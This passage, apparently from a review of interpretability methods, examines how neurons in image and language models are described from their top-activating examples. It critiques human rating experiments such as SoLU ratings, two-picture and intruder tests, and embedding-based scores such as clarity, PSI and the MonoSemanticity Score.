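Taking top examples from several datasets helps, within limits. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion, partly because its top examples come from at least two parts of the Pile and partly because it studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. For other neurons, mixing datasets can conceal the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from pairs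 of datasets, they found that in 62% of cases every sentence from one had a higher activation than every sentence from the other. Pooling such a pair and taking the top ten would give sentences from only one dataset. The other pattern would still be in the data, but at lower activations.

### Below the top examples

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect the top examples account for. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how this changed the model's accuracy and its loss (a measure of prediction error) on each photograph. The neuron's impact $I(x)$ on a photograph is the average of the two changes, each taken as a share of the model's total. The share of the impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of photographs, ranked by activation, is

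$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

Averaged over all neurons, the results were:

| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect are automatic methods of describing neurons. MILAN uses only the top 15 photographs, and CLIP-Dissect uses only the top 100. Each of the top 100 has about 7.6 times the impact of an average photograph, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total impact.

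The weaker activations can also come from different things. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different levels. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only the top examples would call both neurons coherent and miss the dogs. (A judge in search of one concept might connect snow and dogs through sled dogs, which would be worth testing.)

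Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the photograph. This probability comes from human labels or from a separate model that matches images with text. A program chooses up to ten concepts and fits the weights $w_i$ to the neuron's whole range of activation. The explanation for neuron 136 includes 2.78 × snowmobile and 2.60 × ski. If a photograph has a 90% chance of containing skis and a 10% chance of containing a snowmobile, those two terms add about 2.6 to the predicted activation.

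For ResNet-50, these linear explanations used between four and five concepts on average. Their predictions correlated at 0.38 with the real activations on new photographs, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. A harder test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and checks whether the model's loss stays the same. A perfect description scores 1, and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Longer descriptions that cover the full range of activations are therefore better, but they still leave out most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

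### Rare meanings and added noise

Later researchers have widened their samples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI draws examples from ten equal slices of a feature's activations, and that PRISM, a method that can give one neuron several descriptions, samples by percentile. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) kept examples above 75% of a neuron's maximum activation in GPT-2 small, a language model. One neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common one outnumbered the rest by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 examples has about a two-in-three chance of containing only the common behaviour, and a sample needs about 150 examples to have a 95% chance of including the rare one.

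A wide sample can also mislead. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the activations of each neuron in ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, into five ranges and had a program find the best label for each range, such as "black or blue or grey". Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas had earlier judged 31% of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range and judged about 85% polysemantic.

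Some of that increase is real. One neuron, for example, had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. But a neuron passed only if the labels for all its ranges were related, and the labels for the weakest activations often mean nothing. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons had vague labels, mostly colours, like those the program also produces for an untrained network. If the researchers counted these labels, a neuron that responds only to streets could fail because its weakest activations happen to match "black or blue or grey". Even if the researchers excluded these labels, a neuron with several labels has more chances to fail than a neuron with one.

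La Rosa and colleagues also found neurons whose labels become more specific as the activation rises. One activates weakly for streets in general and strongly for streets in particular settings. A judge who sees examples from the whole activation range might call this neuron mixed, although its weak and strong responses are clearly related.

### Whether weak activations matter

The best argument for describing a neuron by its top examples is that the network may not use the weaker activations, in which case the description can leave them out. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a way to test this. If only the highest activations matter, blanking them out should change more predictions than blanking out lower ones.

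La Rosa and colleagues ran this test on the last layer of their network. Blanking out the lowest of the five ranges changed 9.7% of predictions, and blanking out each of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, so the network evidently uses its weaker activations. But blanking out just the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as a whole range, so a single strong activation probably matters far more than a single weak one.

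The lowest activation range also shows that activations can affect the output without representing a concept. Its labels are mostly the vague ones an untrained network would get, yet removing its activations still changes nearly a tenth of the predictions. These activations may act more like a background level that later layers depend on.

The figures from Oikarinen and Weng are open to a similar objection. Their formula adds up absolute values, so a slight improvement on one photograph and a slight harm on another both increase the total. Suppose removing a neuron had an effect of 8 units on each of its top 100 photographs and 1 unit, up or down at random, on each of the other 49,900. The top 100 would then account for 800 units out of 50,700, or 1.6%. Oikarinen and Weng measured almost exactly this share, but in this invented case the weak activations have no consistent effect. Neuron 136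 is better evidence than the averages because its weaker activations come from a recognisable kind of picture.

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by choosing examples according to whether the network needs the neuron, rather than by activation alone. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do something similar with the weights of a small language model. They split the weights into many simple parts and train the split so that only a small fraction of the parts is needed for any given input. A part counts as unnecessary only if it can be removed along with any combination of other unnecessary parts, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The same idea would give a stricter test of neuron 136. If its weak response to dogs is a second meaning, removing only those weak activations should make the model worse at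 recognising dogs in particular, not just change its output slightly on everything.

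## Experiments that ask people to judge the examples

Many of the verdicts described so far came from researchers looking at examples for neurons they were already studying. Several groups have instead run scored experiments, in which they ask people to say whether they see a shared concept, to pick out a new input that activates the neuron, or to spot an example that doesn't belong. Such experiments are still fairly rare. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that interpretability researchers use human evaluation less than people in related areas of language research do.

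### Asking whether a concept comes to mind

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic tried to make a language model's neurons easier to interpret by changing the nonlinearity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one they named SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the total arriving at neuron $i$, and the sum runs over the neurons in the layer. Neurons with large totals suppress the rest, so totals of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature with its own neuron keeps most of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons, at 1 each, shrinks to a quarter in each. The hope was that training would then give more features their own neuron.

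Elhage and colleagues trained models with and without SoLU at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, and drew 60 neurons from each model, 600 in all. Three of the researchers rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 passages, with red shading on the tokens where the neuron fired, and spent one or two minutes on them. The rater marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The raters saw the neurons in random order, without knowing which model each came from.

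At the four smaller model sizes, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At the largest size, 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. With 60 neurons per model, the difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. If so, the score partly measures how quickly raters can recognise a concept.

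Blinding makes the comparison between models fair, but raters can still apply different standards. One rater accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%, although all three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons. When the raters discussed the difference afterwards, they found that the stricter one had been less willing to ignore weak activations. A figure like "35% of neurons are interpretable" therefore depends a good deal on who is rating. Free judgment also has no built-in chance level to compare scores against, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues included random sets of sentences in their BERT experiment.

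The SoLU raters saw few passages that contained the proposed concept but did not activate the neuron. They could therefore mistake a neuron that fires for only some phrases about music for one that fires for all of them.

Another problem is that the raters judged activations from before the layer's output was rescaled, where any features that SoLU hides are hardest to see. Elhage and colleagues added the rescaling step after SoLU because SoLU alone made the models perform like models 30% to 50% smaller. The step restored performance, but it can also enlarge the small activations that SoLU has just suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that unrelated examples were much more common among the weak activations after the rescaling. He knew which examples were which, so this evidence is informal, but it fits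 the researchers' own caveat that SoLU may reveal some features by hiding others.

A neuron passed this experiment if somebody quickly found a plausible concept for its strongest activations. In a note added later, Anthropic's researchers say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can look monosemantic when it fires strongly but not when it fires weakly. Their later paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, used examples from the full range of activation strengths.

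The SoLU raters also had to be able to state the concept. *FaCT* (2025) relaxes this requirement. People rate how clearly a collection of images shows a single concept, from 1 to 5. The instructions allow concepts that are visually clear but hard to name, and warn against concepts that fit too loosely, such as "black" when the highlighting covers only part of a black area.

### Choosing between two pictures

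Other researchers have borrowed from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception, to design a task with a right answer. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a neuron, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new images, and the participant has to say which one activates the neuron more, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

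Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced this task. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran it on 767 units from nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as the reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the differences between models were small. Optimised images helped less than photographs for every model.

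Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether scale makes neurons easier to interpret. Their models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the model with the cat-and-car neuron), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about 1 million images to 400 million. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made neurons easier to interpret, and the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet.

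The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, in which one new image is among the most activating in the dataset and the other is among the least. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same reference images but also tested slightly less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were optimised images. People had evidently learned what the neuron's top examples look like, but much less about how it responds to other images.

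The harder task would be unfair if the less extreme images activated the neuron because of a different concept than the most extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues respond that activations form one smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This is a weak answer, because a neuron that responds to two concepts, like ResNet-50's neuron for skiing and dogs, could also have such a distribution.

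A more serious problem is that people can find the right answer by elimination. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the least activating images make it obvious that the neuron is not a monkey detector, so a participant can choose correctly even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

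Members of the same group later measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the nine strongly activating images with nine from the middle of the ranking, which give little or no information about the neuron. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

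The paper argues that these baselines reverse an earlier ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues had measured 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which are 23 and about 26 points above their respective baselines. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve on its baseline, 40 points against 46, and both models achieved about 57% of the possible improvement. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point gap is weak evidence of which model is more interpretable.

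*Choosing the right basis* used the two-picture task to compare neurons with directions. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and factorised the whole layer's activations on those images:

$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

Each row of $A$ holds the layer's activations for one image. The ten columns of $D$ are directions, or "dictionary elements", and $Z$ holds the amount of each direction in each image. The researchers kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of the 300 images. If the neuron's top examples mix several patterns, this direction should match the most common one.

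For three experiments, 481 people were recruited, and the analysis used the answers of the 392 who passed the checks. In the second and third experiments, the least activating images were chosen to show the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones, which made it harder to answer by elimination.

| Experiment | Model | Neurons | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
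| Elimination made harder | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Elimination made harder | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Suppose that people either know the answer or guess. If guessing succeeds with probability $c$, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know the answer in a share

$$p = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

of trials. In the second experiment this gives 52% for neurons and 70% for dictionary elements, a larger difference than the raw scores suggest. Colin and colleagues concede that their control for elimination only partly worked, so both shares are probably too high.

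The advantage of dictionary elements is good evidence that a neuron's top examples often contain a pattern that is easier to recognise when shown alone. It doesn't show that the neuron's other patterns are unrelated to it, because each comparison used only one of the ten directions.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test began with topic models, which are programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into topics. To test whether the topics made sense to people, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, took the five most probable words in a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to find the word that didn't belong. Most people pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". When the other five words have nothing in common, people can only guess and are right about 17% of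 the time.

Eight people judged each set of words. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. A single odd member can therefore make a set fail the test even when the other members share an obvious concept. Topic models that were better at predicting unseen text tended to have less coherent topics, much as larger image models did not have more interpretable neurons.

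In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the test to the units of sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. The judge sees five short passages. Four activate the unit to a similar degree, and the other activates different units but not this one. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the other. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

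The researchers did the human judging themselves. They averaged 65% on 56 units, or 78% for passages from the top tenth of the activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the units and below 30% on about one in seven. Paulo and Belrose argue that a unit can be shown to be interpretable without a written description, since a person can recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words.

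On 40 units, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. On the full 56, human scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The people mostly scored higher than the model, so the model was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. The task is easier for a language model than writing a description, because the model only has to give the number of a passage.

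These correlations are less reassuring than they look because the two people saw only three to five trials per unit, which makes each score very rough. Claude's correlations with each person separately were 0.86 and 0.69. The figures also measure only whether judges find the same units easy, so two judges' scores could match perfectly even if one noticed a topic and the other a spelling.

### How a neuron with several meanings can pass

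A person can pass the two-picture test by noticing that the new image resembles one of the nine reference images, without finding anything that all nine share. If 4e:55 had three unrelated meanings, a participant who saw cats and cars among the reference images would still choose a new picture of a cat over one of a teapot.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, provide some evidence that this strategy resembles what people do. They wrote a program to take the test and compared its choices with the human answers that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected. The program picks whichever new image is most similar to any single reference image, so it never uses a concept common to all nine. Its agreement with people reached 0.71 for the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is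 perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, where people presumably rely more on recognising objects.

A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Imagine a neuron with $m$ unrelated meanings, all equally common, and a judge who recognises each meaning but sees no connection between them. In the two-picture test, the judge has to guess only if none of the nine reference images has the same meaning as the new one, so the expected accuracy is

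$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{9}$$

In the intruder test, the judge looks for a passage whose meaning no other passage shares. If the neuron has two meanings, the four activating passages all share one meaning in 1/8 of trials and split two and two in 3/8. In both cases, the intruder is the only such passage. In the remaining half of trials, the activating passages split three and one, so two passages fit the description and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the table.

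| Unrelated meanings | Two-picture test | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 56% |
| 5 | 93% | 40% |
| Chance | 50% | 20% |

The two-picture test is poor at detecting extra meanings, because people can pass it by recognising the kinds of image that strongly activate the neuron, however many kinds there are. The intruder test is much better at detecting a mixture, but a neuron with two unrelated meanings could still score 75%, above the average of 65% that Paulo and Belrose measured. Real judges miss things, so a neuron with one meaning that is hard to spot might also score 75%.

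The intruder test is even more lenient when all four passages come from the same part of the activation range. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to another, like the neuron for skiing and dogs, could then pass at every level. Paulo and Belrose checked for this with an intruder that activates the same unit to a different degree. Llama 3.1 70B, another language model, found a weakly activating passage among strongly activating ones up to 51% of the time. Strong and weak examples therefore often differ noticeably, but they could differ in degree, such as mild and extreme anger, rather than in concept.

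People can also pass the test when the images share a single pattern that nobody has named. A participant could presumably have matched the images for high-low frequency detectors by eye before Olah and colleagues worked out what those neurons respond to.

### When the judges lack the knowledge

The opposite error happens when the examples share a concept that the judges don't know. Given the words "Najdorf", "Grünfeld", "Benoni", "Scheveningen" and "Biedermeier", a chess player will recognize four openings and pick out "Biedermeier", a style of furniture, while most other people will have to guess. If those four openings were a neuron's top examples, the neuron would score near 100% with chess players and near 20% with most other judges.

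In early trials by Chang and colleagues, participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to succeed, so the researchers removed all proper nouns from the documents. That made the test fairer to participants, but it could no longer assess topics defined by names. Someone studying a language model can't do the same, because names, programming languages and foreign scripts may be what a neuron responds to. Cammarata's "pr" neuron would probably fail an intruder test with any judge who couldn't read Bengali or decode Base64.

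A low score therefore shows that these judges could not find a pattern in the time they had. Experts would help, but it is hard to know which experts to recruit before somebody has guessed the concept.

Researchers also can't rely on judges to know when they have missed something. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the two-picture test, which people could answer by ruling out one picture, with tasks that don't allow this. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature from a sparse autoencoder, with highlighting to show where it fired. Some then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image, and others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 377 people and six image models.

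People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68. But they were least accurate at clicking in the right place for DINOv2, scoring 71 on a scale where 50 is chance, compared with 86 for the best of the six models. People's descriptions of the same feature also agreed least for DINOv2. The raters in the SoLU experiment were experts and had a stricter rule, but they also based their verdicts on a concept that seemed right to them, and nobody tested that concept on new text.

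## Scores computed from the similarity of the examples

People can't judge hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time, so several groups have replaced the human judge with a second model. They run a neuron's top examples through an encoder, which turns each example into a vector called an embedding, and compute how similar the embeddings are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A set of examples counts as coherent if its members are similar on average, so nobody has to name a concept.

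### Clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the pictures that activate a neuron most, usually 30 for ImageNet. They crop each picture to the part that matters to the neuron and embed the crops. The neuron's clarity is the average similarity over all pairs of its $n$ crops:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

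Suppose the examples are two cats and two cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.1 across kinds. Of the six pairs, two score 0.9 and four score 0.1, so clarity is 2.2/6, or 0.37.

Low clarity could mean that the examples form two tidy groups or that they are all loosely related. SemanticLens has a separate polysemanticity score for this. A clustering program splits the embeddings into two groups and adds up each group to get its centre, $c_1$ or $c_2$. The score is

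$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(c_1, c_2)$$

If every embedding has length 1, the dot product of the cat centre and the car centre is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and each centre has a squared length of 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Their similarity is 0.4/3.8, or about 0.11, so polysemanticity is about 0.89. The table gives both scores for this set and four other invented sets. Where a set has no natural groups, polysemanticity is calculated as if the program split the set in half.

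| Examples | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| Two cats and two cars | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Four images, every pair at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30 images, every pair at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 29 images alike at 0.9, one stranger at 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30 images, every pair at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The unrelated image barely changes clarity because it appears in only 29 of the 435 pairs. A neuron with a rare second meaning would therefore have almost the same clarity as a neuron with one meaning. Polysemanticity, by contrast, compares the two centres without weighting them by the number of images each represents, so one unrelated image produces the same 0.89 as an even split between cats and cars.

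In a ResNet-34 image classifier that Dreyer and colleagues trained on 26 ImageNet classes, the neurons averaged 0.45 for clarity and 0.92 for polysemanticity, based on 50 pictures each. The polysemanticity average could mean either that most of these neurons respond to two distinct subjects or that most sets of 50 pictures contain a few that don't match the rest.

When the same kind of network was trained only to tell animals from objects, clarity averaged 0.37 and polysemanticity 0.85. By these measures, training on all 26 classes unexpectedly made the neurons both clearer and more polysemantic.

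### How well the scores match human judgment

Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with the judgments of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To test clarity, they asked participants to choose the clearer of two sets of pictures and to rate single sets from "very unclear" to "very clear". To test polysemanticity, they showed participants a neuron's top 20 crops and asked whether they had no common theme, one theme, two, or three or more. The correlations between the computed scores and the human answers were above 0.74. The polysemanticity score matched people's answers about the number of themes better than the clarity score did.

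These correlations come from careful participants, because the researchers discarded 88 of 306 completed questionnaires, mostly for poor performance on control questions with a known answer. The researchers also counted "no common theme" as halfway between one theme and several. A set of examples with no visible theme leads people to call a neuron polysemantic, so counting that answer as fully polysemantic might have changed the correlations.

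*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on its MonoSemanticity Score, which also averages similarities. In 1,000 questions, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three people chose the set from the higher-scoring unit 79% of the time. This agreement was about 56%, close to guessing, when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% for the largest differences.

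This is good evidence that the score measures how alike pictures look to people, but weaker evidence that it measures whether they share a concept, because people were asked about similarity. If a neuron responds to one unusual property of otherwise different pictures, both people and the score would rank it below a neuron whose pictures look more alike, even though its pictures do share a concept.

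### The Polysemanticity Index

The scores so far have no built-in chance level. Gupta and Kumar (2025) try to add one in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, embed them with CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), and divide them into two to five groups. Their Polysemanticity Index (PSI) combines three measurements of this grouping.

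**Cluster quality, $S$.** For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance from the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. $S$ is the average over all patches of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If distance is 1 minus similarity, the two cats and two cars have $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, so $S$ is 0.89. If every pair of the four images had a similarity of 0.5, $S$ would be 0.

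**Label alignment, $Q$.** This measures how closely the groups match the dataset's class labels:

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}$$

Here $y$ is the label, $l$ is the group, $I$ is their mutual information and $H$ is the entropy of each. $Q$ is 1 if one group is all cats and the other all cars, and 0 if groups and labels are unrelated.

**Semantic distinctness**, $D$, measures how clearly one short text fits each group. CLIP compares each group's centre with 1,602 short texts, and $D$ is the average gap between the best match and the second best.

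Each measurement $X$ is then compared with its mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $s_X$ on randomised data, called a null, and squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu_X)/s_X}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D$$

A neuron at chance on all three parts gets 0.5³, or 0.125. A neuron two standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.88³, or 0.68. Gupta and Kumar multiply the parts so that a neuron needs all three kinds of evidence, but the formula doesn't strictly require all three. A neuron four standard deviations above chance on $S$ and $Q$ but at chance on $D$ gets 0.48, which is higher than the 0.39 for a neuron one standard deviation above chance on all three.

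Two of the ingredients, $S$ and $D$, have more basic problems. To randomise $S$, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the embeddings together, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated data should have almost the same $S$ as the original. It is hard to see how the procedure they describe could produce the perfect separation from chance they report for $S$. $D$ measures whether each group has a clear name, not whether the names differ, so two groups that both clearly match "dog" would get a high $D$.

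Gupta and Kumar applied PSI to ResNet-50, using pictures from a smaller version of ImageNet. The median score in the last group of layers was above the 75th percentile for the group before it, and they conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. But the earlier neurons tended to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which occur in many classes. Later neurons respond more to whole objects and their parts, so their groups of pictures match class labels and object names better. This would raise $Q$ and $D$ even if neurons at both depths had the same number of meanings.

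They also intervened on ten high-scoring neurons from the last group of layers. In a picture that activated the neuron, they replaced the most activating patch with another and measured the change:

| Replacement | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same group | Rose by 0.15 on average |
| Patch from the neuron's other group | Fell |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | Fell |
| Patch from the same group, pasted elsewhere | About 0 |

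The groups therefore differ in a way that affects the neuron, which similarity alone could not have shown. But the fall for the neuron's other group is puzzling. Those patches were also among the 50 that activated the neuron most, so if it had two independent meanings, either kind of patch should excite it. Perhaps a patch excites the neuron only in its original surroundings. In that case, the test shows that the neuron depends on context, but not that it has two meanings.

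The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.4. Changing the model that processes the texts produced values of $D$ that correlated with the old ones at 0.21. The main result is uncertain too, because the paper reports PSI's success at telling real neurons from randomised ones as 0.987 in one place and 0.599 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. PSI may be useful for finding neurons to examine more closely, but a single neuron's score is not reliable enough to establish what that neuron does.

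### Why the encoder changes the score

Clarity and PSI use only top examples. The MonoSemanticity Score uses every picture in a dataset and gives more weight to pairs that both activate the neuron strongly. Pach and colleagues rescale each neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde a_i$ is the rescaled activation on picture $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, the score is the weighted average

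$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde a_i\,\tilde a_j}$$

(The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but its text describes a weighted average and its published scores fit one.)

The score depends heavily on the encoder. Pach and colleagues used two encoders to score the same neurons from the last layer of a large CLIP model. The average score was 0.01 with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model.

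The difference comes from how the encoders arrange their embeddings. Many encoders crowd them into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get a large positive similarity, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains. If the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated inputs would have a similarity near 0. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) measured the average similarity between pictures for three image encoders. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3.

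A score of 0.48 from CLIP is therefore roughly what random pictures would get. Subtracting the chance level $b$ and rescaling, which gives $(\mathrm{MS}-b)/(1-b)$, can correct for this. For one sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, the units averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. Using the original neurons' averages as the chance levels changes these to 0.22 and 0.27, which removes most of the disagreement between DINOv2 and CLIP.

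*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports MonoSemanticity Scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language in one layer, and infers that single visual concepts are harder to learn. That inference is safe only if two random pictures are about as similar to each other as two random pieces of text.

Rescaling also causes a problem for ordinary neurons. The values in CLIP's layers can be negative, so a typical picture's rescaled activation may be near the middle of the range instead of at 0. Suppose ten of 1,000 pictures activate a neuron fully and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. If the other 990 pictures have a rescaled activation of 0, the score is 0.9. If they have a rescaled activation of 0.5, their pairs outweigh those among the top ten, and the score is 0.01. A person looking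 at the top ten would see the same coherent set in both cases.

This probably explains why Pach and colleagues found almost no variation in score among the original neurons, whose best and worst scores both rounded to 0.01 with DINOv2. For such neurons, the MonoSemanticity Score mostly measures how often they are active, and a low score is poor evidence that their top examples are mixed. The score also gives the least weight to the most negative activations, so it doesn't detect concepts that a neuron represents with strongly negative values.

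### When one concept gets a low score

Average similarity also penalises broad concepts. If a neuron responds to all mammals and every pair of its 30 examples has a similarity of 0.3, its clarity is 0.30. A neuron with 15 nearly identical cats and 15 nearly identical cars, again with similarities of 0.9 within each kind and 0.1 between them, has a clarity of 0.49. Ranking by clarity would put this neuron above the mammal neuron, even though cats and cars are unrelated. The two-group score gets this case right, at 0.13 for the mammals and 0.89 for the cats and cars, provided the clustering program splits the mammals evenly.

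Something like this may have happened in a recommender system for clothes. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 50 units on a system that represents each product in an Amazon fashion dataset by 20 numbers. They adapted the MonoSemanticity Score by measuring similarity in the recommender's own embeddings. They then had a language model label each unit from the details of its top products.

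The scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.201. Unit N3 scored only 0.076, although its label was women's apparel. Alfasi and colleagues explain that its products share a category but are scattered across the embedding space. That makes sense for a recommender, which learns from who buys what. A wedding dress and running leggings are both women's clothes, but they may have few buyers in common.

The label could be the problem instead. Women's products made up more than half of the system's recommendations, so many sets of products might get the label "women's apparel" without sharing anything more specific. Alfasi and colleagues tested whether the label describes something the system uses, but only on N3 and five other units together. Multiplying all six activations by 1.5 raised the share of women's products from 53% to 54%. This effect is too small and too indirect to show whether the label or the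 score is right about N3.

An encoder can also miss a shared property because it learned to sort pictures by something else. An encoder trained on object categories would probably place a cat's face, the nose of a train and the corner of a pool table far apart, so 4e:55 would get a low clarity score even if the V-shape reading were correct. Cropping removes distracting backgrounds but doesn't change which properties the encoder has learned to represent. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is low for abstract concepts whose examples look unrelated at first glance. They also warn that an encoder must represent the subject well, and for a skin cancer classifier they used a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin lesions.

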